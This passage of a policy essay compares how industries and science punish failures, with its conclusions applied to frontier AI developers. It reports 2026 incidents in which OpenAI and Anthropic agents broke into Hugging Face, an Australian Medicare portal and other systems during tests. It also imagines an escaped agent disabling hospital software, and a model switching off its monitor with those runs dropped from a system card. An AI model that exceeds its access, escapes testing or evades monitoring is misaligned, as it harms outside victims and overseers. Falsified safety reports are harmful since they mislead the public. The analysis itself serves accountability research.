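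The comparison between the two schemes has a similar problem, because INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways at once and nobody can say how much the grades, the insurer or the regulator each contributed. The American commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but didn't think peer pressure was enough on its own. Claims Journal reported the view of the commission's co-chairman that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) described one possible version, in which both insurers and regulators would receive assessments of drilling projects.

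### Which one the AI accord resembles

The White House accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in one respect, because it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so no rival chief executive, insurer or regulator has to see its findings. Like the chemical codes, the accord describes controls a company should have but doesn't set a level of safety it must reach.

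The signatories have agreed to meet regularly, so they could start showing one another their assessments. That would be harder for them than it was for the nuclear operators. In INPO's early decades, most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching one another to run reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a detailed safety report might help a rival build a better model. A grade would reveal much less. Like NASA's scheme for pilots, INPO gives customers nothing to act on, because it keeps its findings from the public.

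The oil commission faced the same objection about secrecy and answered it with the chapter title *Safety is not proprietary*. It wanted the industry to transform its safety culture, but also asked for more effective government oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's warning that an industry's reputation, "and perhaps its viability, ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members."

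AI developers would feel that pressure only if the public blamed all of them for one company's failure. If customers moved to a competitor instead, the competitor would have little reason to help prevent the next failure. Even with a shared reputation, the most careless developer might refuse to join the accord or might ignore a bad grade. The nuclear industry had a regulator that could close a careless company's plant, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a developer's training run.

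## What has followed serious AI incidents, and what could follow a worse one?

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies lose trust mainly by harming the people they deal with. Enough serious AI incidents have now occurred to see whether the same is true of AI companies, though good figures are available for few of them. A suspended permit counts as a legal penalty rather than a reputational sanction, even if the regulator acts because it no longer trusts the company.

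### The end of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise staff had played officials a video of the accident but hadn't mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. The firm also criticised Cruise's adversarial attitude to regulators.

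Within days, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the US. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. The company's own valuation of its shares fell by about half. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise's fines were trivial by comparison, about $2.1 million in total. The company paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

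However, customers didn't cause Cruise's failure, because they couldn't ride in its driverless cars once the state had suspended its permits. Cruise had also been losing money long before the accident, and General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition when it gave up on the business. Much of that competition came from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, which was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. Regulators and passengers could tell the two companies apart, so Waymo kept growing while Cruise was off the road.

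The Cruise case is therefore good evidence that a regulator that controls a company's permit can stop the company quickly, especially if it seems to be hiding something. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because developers need no comparable permit to train or sell a model in the US.

### Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Grok often complied, and many of the victims had never used it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

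Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain, California and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Investors, the Pentagon and users showed little sign of losing trust in xAI. On 6 January, during the scandal, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. The following week, the US defence secretary said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to nearly 18% in January.

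The scandal could still have hurt xAI. Its investors had probably committed their money before it began, and Grok might have grown even faster without it. But xAI made its concessions when governments were blocking Grok and threatening legal action, while its investors and users as a whole gave it little reason to change.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Users briefly punished OpenAI in early 2026. On 27 February, just after Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over refusing to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president had made a large political donation, and the agreement drew far more attention to the campaign.

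Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. ChatGPT downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. Downloads of Claude rose 51% on 28 February, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

These numbers cover only one weekend, and we can't tell from a percentage rise in uninstalls how many people left or whether they came back. The organisers later claimed 2.5 million participants, including some who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign's messages. That is about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time. If all the participants had been paying subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its 50 million subscribers.

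OpenAI still made a concession. Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Some of its own employees had also objected, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone.

This is the clearest case of consumers punishing one AI developer and rewarding another. Unlike the language models in *CoopEval*, consumers favoured a company that had just behaved as they wanted. But this complaint was unusually easy to act on, because OpenAI had signed an agreement on terms its main rival had publicly refused, and users could switch to that rival in a few minutes. Users can rarely compare developers so simply after a safety failure.

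### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anyone who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the first incident would have moved to a company with a similar problem.

OpenAI later disclosed that another of its agents had breached an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament.

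| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending breaks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
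| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. But the company took 83 days to tell the victim, and its security team had documented the breach four weeks before it did.

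Australia responded with plans for new laws. In November, the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that approvals for data centres might also face closer scrutiny.

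The government didn't try to cut OpenAI off, though. A country can't easily shun foreign developers when it depends on them for information about their models. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's initial disclosure "inadequate" but its later cooperation constructive. The review recommended exchanging staff with AI companies and encouraging them to do research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them.

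CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found any wrongdoing.

The European Commission may go further and open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing, so officials would have to argue that failing to assess risks during internal research still falls under the Act.

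OpenAI also faces lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the complaint relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the company calls the case meritless.

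California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second lawsuit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The state wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up money it made from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out when other major AI companies had faced similar problems.

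These cases could become expensive, but none had produced a known fine or judgment by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic still have to pay lawyers and hand over documents they might have preferred to keep private.

### Looking for the lost trust

Investors have shown little sign of abandoning Anthropic. In November, months after it disclosed its agents' break-ins, the company sold shares to the public for the first time. It had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but offered 980 million at $83, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The offering raised $81 billion, $17 billion more than the most it would have raised under the original plan, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

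The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, then opened 9.5% lower on the second. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic stock plunges at the opening bell on Wall Street* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about high spending on AI, which are unrelated to rogue agents. The shares gained 10.98% on 4 December, when news of the planned European investigations broke, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

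That gain doesn't mean investors welcomed an investigation, since the news may have come too late in the day to affect trading, and other news could have pushed the price up. Anthropic's price history is also too short for a proper event study. Investors might have paid more for a company without any incidents. The evidence only rules out a loss of trust large enough to spoil the sale.

OpenAI did postpone its listing. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026 and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If investors' doubts about safety contributed to the decision, the delay may be the largest financial consequence of the incidents so far. But Altman didn't say that investors had asked for it, and a company that can raise billions privately doesn't lose much by waiting. Martin wrote that same week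 that both companies were preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars, which suggests that investors still valued them highly despite the incidents.

For the other groups, there is even less to measure.

| Who could withdraw | What is publicly known after the agent incidents |
|---|---|
| Users | No reliable estimate of people leaving because of them |
| Large customers | No prominent departure clearly caused by them |
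| Staff | Public warnings and at least one resignation, mostly about the race as a whole |
| Recruits | No figures on job offers that people turned down |
| Insurers | Some were already excluding AI risks before the incidents |

Customers and recruits may have reacted to an incident even where no figure records it. Large customers sign long contracts and rarely announce that they have restricted an agent's access or moved some work elsewhere. Recruits who decline an offer seldom say publicly why.

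Earlier, in late 2025, US insurers including Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A blanket exclusion is closer to stigma than to a sanction on careless conduct, because it makes AI riskier to use no matter who built it. Insurers would encourage caution only if they could identify careful developers and charge them less.

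The harm so far has been limited. Hugging Face and the Australian government had to investigate and repair their systems, but no one is known to have died, and most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic lost nothing. A much worse incident might provoke a different reaction.

### A projection: an incident with many outside victims

In a hypothetical incident, an agent escapes during an internal test at a leading developer and disables a company that supplies software to hospitals. Several hundred hospitals lose access to patients' records for two weeks, and some patients die because they are treated too late. Almost none of the victims had any dealings with the developer. The responses in the table are extrapolated from the cases above and are not a forecast.

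| Group | First days | Following months | Following years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Some delete the app and try a rival's | Many drift back | Few still choose a chatbot because of the incident |
| Large customers | Cut agents off from sensitive systems | Demand audits and guarantees | Divide their work among several developers |
| Staff and recruits | Protest, leak or resign | Top candidates choose other employers | Return if the company seems to have changed |
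| Investors | Sell shares | Postpone new funding or demand new managers | Judge the company mainly by its growth |
| Insurers | Check whether existing policies cover the damage | Raise prices or exclude agents | Offer cover to developers that pass inspections |
| Governments | Demand information, and perhaps a halt | Investigate, hold hearings and draft laws | License developers, fine them or prosecute |

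The responses in the first column are the most plausible. ChatGPT users reacted within a day in February, and large customers can restrict an agent's access without ending a contract. Governments would probably move faster than California did with Cruise, since deaths in hospitals would create far more pressure. But California only had to suspend a permit, while a US agency might first have to find a legal power to stop a developer.

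Later responses are much more uncertain. Investors might sell heavily and buy again within months if customers stayed. Prosecutors would have to show what the company knew, and courts could take years to decide who should pay.

### How much would it cost?

Both rough estimates are for a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, and its initial market value of $1.5 trillion. The first assumes blame stays unclear, and the second assumes the public and the courts clearly blame this developer. All the percentages and compensation figures are guesses.

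| Loss | Unclear blame | Clear blame |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust: customers leave | $1.3 billion (2% of revenue for a year) | $27 billion (20% for two years) |
| Legal: governments halt sales | None | $17 billion (three months) |
| Legal: compensation | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Legal: fines | None | $2 billion (the EU's maximum) |
| Total | $3.3 billion | $66 billion |

The larger total is close to the roughly $65 billion that the Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP, mostly in clean-up, compensation and penalties. It is only 4.4% of the developer's market value, and the smaller total is 0.2%. Lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit, and both estimates leave out any lasting damage to growth. If investors came to expect profits to be a fifth lower for good, the company would lose about $300 billion in value.

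These totals can be used to estimate how much extra testing is worth to a developer. Suppose the testing would reduce the chance of this incident by one percentage point. If the incident would cost the developer $3.3 billion, the testing is worth up to $33 million, or about four hours' revenue. If it would cost $66 billion, the testing is worth up to $660 million, or three and a half days' revenue. If the incident would end the business, as the accident helped to end Cruise, the testing is worth up to $15 billion, or nearly three months' revenue.

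On these numbers, the risk of losing some customers would financially justify very little delay. The risk that a government might shut the company down would justify much more, even if a shutdown was fairly unlikely. The calculation also includes only the developer's own losses. If the hospitals and patients suffered $20 billion in damage and recovered only $2 billion, the other $18 billion would give the developer no financial reason to be careful.

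### What could soften the reaction

Many customers would find it hard to leave. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. CrowdStrike's own customers suffered much of the damage, yet that autumn the company reported that it was still retaining more than 97% of its subscription revenue. Replacing software that runs throughout a business is slow and risky. A company that has built its work around one developer's agents would face a similar problem, so the guess of a 20% loss in revenue may be too high.

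Blame could also be hard to assign. The hospital supplier might have ignored a known weakness, an outside contractor might have set up the test badly, or the agent might have used another company's model. California's law stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the developer can still argue that somebody else caused the damage or that nobody could have foreseen it. If the evidence is in the developer's records, the public may have lost interest by the time a court sees it.

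Leaving a developer for a rival with a similar record would seem pointless to people. OpenAI has already argued that California singled it out, and after a worse incident a developer could point to every break-in its competitors had disclosed. That argument would be less persuasive if one major developer had a much better record. If none did, people might turn against the whole industry, as Americans did against chemical companies after Bhopal. They might use less AI or demand stricter laws, but neither response would reward the most careful company.

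Finally, users and journalists might care intensely about an incident for a few weeks, then return to concerns such as price and quality. Governments act more slowly but stay with an issue for longer. Australia announced its plans for a regulator two months after learning of the Medicare breach, even though the direct harm was minor. It doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027, when few people may remember the breach, but the penalties would apply to any later breach.

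## How does science punish research misconduct, and what would carry over to AI developers?

Before a government can penalise a company, somebody has to establish what happened and who was responsible, and science has a long-standing procedure for this. When someone accuses a scientist of faking results, the scientist's employer investigates, a public funder can cut off the scientist's funding, and other scientists decide whether to keep citing the work. AI developers also do research and report the results, most importantly when they test whether a model is safe, so a similar procedure might suit developers who are dishonest about their results.

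### From a complaint to a ban

In the US, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees research funded by the government's health agencies. It defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data. Falsification is manipulating equipment or materials, or changing or leaving out results, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is using other people's ideas, results or words without credit.

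Under US federal regulations (eCFR), bad research is misconduct only if it departs significantly from what the relevant research community accepts and the scientist acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The charge must also be more likely true than not. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error Guidance* (2025) adds that what looks like misconduct may be an honest error, which doesn't count.

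The accused scientist's university does most of the work. The eCFR sets deadlines for its part.

| Stage | Who is in charge | What they decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A university official | Whether the allegation fits the definition and is specific enough to check | None, but the official must act promptly |
| Inquiry | An official or a committee | Whether the allegation has enough substance to investigate | 90 days, or longer with a written reason |
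| Investigation | People with relevant expertise and no unresolved conflict of interest | Whether misconduct occurred | 180 days, unless ORI allows more |
| Federal review | ORI | Whether to make its own finding, settle or close the case | None |
| Appeal | An administrative law judge | Whether to uphold ORI's findings and penalties | The accused has 30 days to request it |

The university must secure the research records, if possible before telling the scientist about the allegation. If the scientist knowingly destroys records after being told, that is evidence of misconduct. If ORI makes a finding, HHS can require corrections, supervise the scientist's work or bar the scientist from advisory roles, according to the eCFR. Debarment, a ban on federal funding, goes through a separate process.

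These rules apply to allegations received on or after 1 January 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) gives universities 90 days for an inquiry, up from 60 in the 2005 version. HHS also proposed letting ORI publish notices about university investigations that didn't lead to an ORI finding, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected that it would overreach and breach confidentiality. Universities can therefore still decide whether to make such cases public.

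A case under the old rules shows how slow the process can be. Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, describes how it began in 2009 at Rice University in Houston. A graduate student revising a manuscript with the chemist Ariel Fernández noticed that one image covered another that didn't support the paper's hypothesis. Fernández told him the results were legitimate. The student then found images that seemed to come from other people's unrelated experiments, and he told the university.

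A Rice panel concluded that Fernández had acted intentionally. He had said that scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly did some of the work, but he threatened to sue if the panel told them about the investigation, so it never asked them. In June 2010, Rice sent ORI a 92-page report describing repeated and deliberate misconduct. Under a settlement, the university then paid Fernández $240,000 and agreed to end its proceedings without formal findings or sanctions, and he agreed to leave in 2011.

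The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) took 12 years to send him its charges. He appealed, and in May 2025 a judge ruled for ORI without a hearing. ORI found fabricated or falsified results in 12 published papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. In March 2026, HHS barred him from federal funding for 15 years. ORI also said it would ask journals to correct or retract 11 of the papers.

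Fernández denies the misconduct. He says he did only theoretical work at Rice, and that officials revived the case because he had argued in 2021 that the virus that causes covid-19 came from a laboratory. He showed reporters an email that seemed to support this, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told Retraction Watch that it believes the email isn't authentic.

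Most penalties are much lighter, and in 65% of ORI's cases they last three years. HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026) describes one such penalty, for a former postdoctoral researcher at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York who had faked images in an unpublished manuscript. Before he can work on research funded by the health agencies, ORI must approve a plan for supervising him. At least two senior researchers, who can't be his boss or his collaborators, must inspect his original data every quarter. They must also check whatever he reports before it goes out, and write to ORI every six months.

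The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) itself finds misconduct in very few cases. The table draws on its *CY 2024 ORI Annual Report* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations ORI received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases ORI closed after a university investigation | 80 | 127 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| The university found misconduct, but ORI made no finding of its own | 43 | 82 |
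| The university found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |

In those two years, ORI added its own finding in only eight of the 133 cases in which universities had established misconduct. When ORI doesn't pursue a case, the university's verdict still stands, and ORI may think the university's penalty was enough. But other scientists may never hear of the case. ORI used to average about ten findings a year, and the drop in 2025 raised questions about staff cuts and leadership changes, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025).

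### What other scientists do

Scientists can punish a colleague without waiting for ORI. When a journal retracts a paper, readers learn that they should no longer rely on it, and they may start to doubt the author's other papers too. Citations help scientists win jobs and grants, so a drop in citations to an author's earlier work is a rough measure of lost reputation, much as a fall in share price is for a company.

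Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured that drop for 1,737 authors who had each had one paper retracted. They compared 45,039 of these authors' earlier, unretracted papers with papers from the same field and year that had gathered citations at the same rate until the retraction. They estimated the penalty from the difference in citations afterwards.

| | Authors reported the problem | Someone else reported it |
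|---|---|---|
| Citations to the retracted paper, five or more years later | −86% | −82% |
| Citations to each earlier paper, first two years | No significant loss | −5% |
| Citations to each earlier paper, five or more years later | No significant loss | −12.5% |

The authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations when somebody else had reported the problem. This is a small loss for any one paper, but the authors had about 26 earlier papers each. Together these lost 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that an average retracted paper lost.

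The result for authors who reported their own problems is encouraging. It suggests that a community can forgive people who own up, even when nobody organises the forgiveness. But Lu and colleagues point out that these authors' mistakes may have been more innocent or easier to explain. A scientist who confessed to fraud might not be treated the same way.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to faculty members' earlier work fell by about 10% after they had a paper retracted. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. By contrast, Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* presents data in which the most eminent 10% of authors lose hardly any citations to their other work. Fame may protect senior co-authors whom readers don't blame, but increase the penalty for those they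 do.

The penalty also reaches people who did nothing wrong. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied papers on topics similar to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers. As Clancy explains, they chose papers that shared keywords with a retracted paper but none of its authors, and compared them with the papers published just before and after in the same journals. Citations to the related papers fell by 5% to 10% and stayed lower. The drop was larger if the retraction involved misconduct.

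New papers and funding in the affected fields also declined. Azoulay and colleagues think scientists may have avoided these fields to protect their own reputations, which would be stigma. But scientists may also have learned that the fields rested on weak results, which would be a sensible reason to leave even without stigma.

Former collaborators suffer too, even when they had no part in the misconduct. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, found that after a scientist's misconduct came to light, other scientists cited these innocent collaborators 8% to 9% less often than a comparison group. Hussinger and Pellens warn that this could discourage whistleblowers, since the people best placed to notice a fraud often work with the person committing it.

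*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* found that an accusation of scientific misconduct had no statistically significant effect on citations to a scholar's retracted papers or to their other papers. Both estimates were negative, however, so the study doesn't rule out a penalty. An accusation may also do less damage than a retraction, because readers can wait to see whether it is true.

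*Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but that a retracted paper is still cited about twice a year.

### What happens to their careers

A misconduct finding by the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) usually does serious damage to a scientist's career. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* compares how much 44 faculty members published before and after ORI named them. Their output fell by a median of about 92%.

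A few sanctioned researchers recover very well. Nearly half of the 284 researchers whom HHS sanctioned over 25 years published at least one more study, according to The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*. Only 8% received NIH funding again, but 17 of them won a total of $101 million.

Retractions are less drastic than federal findings, and many follow from honest errors. *Characterizing the Effect of Retractions on Publishing Careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2025) found that authors often stop publishing around the time of a retraction, especially if they are inexperienced or the retraction attracts a lot of attention. Those who stay tend to keep and form more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* counts 2,332 Americans with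 at least one retracted paper on a list of the world's most cited scientists. That is 2.8% of the Americans on the list, compared with 8.2% for China and 9.2% for India.

### How much goes undetected

Anonymous surveys suggest that far more scientists cheat than the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) names. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified results, though several may have meant the same colleague.

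Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) found higher figures among nearly 7,000 Dutch academics in *Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices, Research Misconduct and Their Potential Explanatory Factors*. They used a method in which some people, chosen at random, give a set answer instead of a truthful one, so no individual's reply reveals what that person did. About 4% had fabricated data and about 4% had falsified data in the previous three years. But only a fifth of those invited took part, and people who misunderstand the method can inflate a small percentage.

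Little is known about how likely researchers are to be caught for misconduct. As a rough comparison, the NIH supports about 300,000 researchers, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) closed an average of 67 cases a year in 2024 and 2025 in which misconduct had been established.

| Survey | Offenders it would imply among 300,000 researchers | Established cases over the same time | Share caught |
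|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, at least once in a career | 6,000 | 2,000 in 30 years | About a third |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues, fabrication in the past three years | 12,900 | 200 in three years | Under 2% |

Neither estimate is reliable, since the surveys cover other countries and fields, and guilty people may lie or decline to answer. The upper estimate is probably too high, because Fanelli's surveys mostly asked people directly about misconduct that could end their careers.

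Many suspicious papers stay in the literature even after somebody has noticed them. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editorial by a journal's editor-in-chief, cites a study of more than 17,000 papers discussed on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them, though some of the comments may have been mistaken or trivial.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on their author lists, have made research misconduct a much bigger problem. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, twice as many as in 2020, and over 8,000 of them came from a single publisher, Hindawi. In April 2025, a Sage journal retracted almost 700. Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The Entities Enabling Scientific Fraud at Scale Are Large, Resilient, and Growing Rapidly* (2025) that the number of suspected paper-mill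 articles doubles every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles about every 15 years.

ORI's procedure starts with one accused scientist and an employer that receives US health funding. It wasn't designed for a business that sells papers to authors around the world. That business has no such employer, and if a journal catches one batch of papers, the seller can take the next batch elsewhere.

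### Do the penalties deter anyone?

It is much easier to show that scientists suffer after getting caught than that fear of getting caught stops them from cheating, because nobody can randomly assign some universities to punish fraud and others to ignore it. Lu and colleagues suggest that fear of losing citations may discourage false results, but they measured only what happened after a retraction.

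The best available evidence on whether research integrity policies deter misconduct is indirect. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 retracted papers with other papers from the same journal issues. Retractions were more likely for authors in countries that lack such policies or pay scientists cash for publishing. The first result is consistent with deterrence, but countries with these policies differ from others in many ways, which could also explain it.

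The Dutch survey points in the same direction. Academics were less likely to admit to misconduct if they thought it was likely to be detected, or if they felt more strongly about scientific norms. But an academic who has got away with fraud would think detection unlikely, so the belief could be a result of the misconduct rather than its cause.

If a third of offenders get caught, a penalty three times as large as the gain is enough to deter a scientist who thinks only about gains and losses. If 2% get caught, the penalty has to be 50 times as large as the gain, and even losing a career may not be that bad. Delay weakens deterrence further, because someone who discounts the future at 10% a year gives a penalty 17 years away only a fifth of its full weight. Fernández lost his post at Rice much sooner than that, but he left with a payment and no formal finding against him.

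Most scientists probably don't calculate like this. Many wouldn't fake data even if nobody could catch them, and the penalties may help maintain that norm by showing that the profession takes it seriously. That effect would be important, but none of these studies can measure it.

### How AI developers differ

Frontier AI has some equivalent of most parts of this system, but the equivalents are weaker or belong to the company itself.

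| Feature | US health research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The offence | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | No shared definition for safety tests |
| The record | The university must secure it when a complaint arrives | The developer controls it |
| The judge | A university panel, then ORI, then an administrative law judge | Courts and regulators with broader duties |
| Exclusion | HHS can cut off a scientist or a whole university | Investors and customers each decide for themselves |
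| The first investigator | The employer, with ORI checking its work | Usually the employer |
| Who bears the penalty | Mostly a named scientist | Mostly the company |

Developers could adopt science's definition of misconduct almost unchanged. A safety test is an experiment, and making up its results or leaving out the bad ones misleads readers just as it would in a medical paper. But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and developers haven't agreed on much. They run different tests and set their own thresholds. Their safety claims are also often vague, as Cotra complained, which makes it hard to prove that someone falsified them.

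Outsiders also have less to inspect in AI developers' work. The postdoctoral researcher at Mount Sinai had reused cell images to represent different experiments, flipping some of them, which a careful reader can spot. A system card may give only a percentage for a test result. Other researchers can try to repeat the test on a released model, but not on one that the developer uses only internally.

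The employer's interest in the outcome is a more serious problem. A university gains some prestige and grant money from a star scientist's fake results, but most of the benefit goes to the scientist. An AI developer that understates a danger benefits directly, because it can release the model sooner. Its investigators might have to report to the executives who approved the release.

ORI partly solves this problem for universities by threatening their federal research money, which they value more than any one scientist. A university can't receive research money from the federal health agencies without an active assurance that it follows the misconduct rules. ORI can revoke the assurance if the university breaks those rules repeatedly or seriously, according to the eCFR. It can also make the failure public or have HHS take over the university's cases. In 2025, ORI reviewed more than 6,000 assurance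 records and handled 18 cases of possible non-compliance.

No funder has that kind of power over a frontier developer. Anthropic has many shareholders, who have no common rule for withdrawing their money and can get it out only by selling their shares to someone else. A very large cloud provider or a government could come closer, but only if it made honest testing a condition of doing business with the developer.

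Rice's settlement shows that employers are still tempted to resolve misconduct cases quietly, even under federal supervision. The case continued only because Rice had already sent its report to ORI. If an AI developer investigated itself and reached the same kind of settlement, there would be no equivalent of ORI to continue the case.

Punishing individuals would have advantages in AI, because a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while a ban stays with the person responsible. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) can notify a sanctioned scientist's current employer, so a scientist who changes jobs can't count on leaving the record behind. By contrast, a safety researcher who faked results at one AI company could move to another without anybody there finding out.

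But the person who wrote a misleading report may have been following orders, and banning that person would let the company keep what it gained. The company might also blame a junior employee. A fair system would have to examine who knew that results were missing and who decided to leave them out, and penalise the company as well if its managers were involved.

Guilt by association could also discourage people at AI developers from reporting misconduct. If employers came to distrust everyone from a safety team that had published false results, the honest members of the team would have a strong reason to say nothing. They may also own shares in the company, which would give them a financial reason that few university researchers have. A developer or regulator that wants them to speak up would have to protect their reputations as well as their jobs. Under the rules for health research, universities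 must take reasonable steps to protect both.

### A misreported safety test

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests to see whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so six times. A manager decides that something must have been wrong with those six runs and removes them. The system card then reports no failures in 194 runs, without mentioning the others.

A reader of the published result could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%. With the missing runs included, the estimated rate is 3%, about twice that limit.

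Under ORI's definition, this would be falsification if the omission made the record inaccurate and the manager acted at least recklessly. Removing the six runs might be reasonable if the logs show that a server had crashed during all of them, though the card should have included a note about it. A panel might well call the decision reckless if the manager never looked at the logs, and it was deliberate if the manager had seen that the runs were sound.

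Several existing bodies could take up part of the case.

| Body | What it could do |
|---|---|
| ORI | Nothing, unless US health agencies had supported the research |
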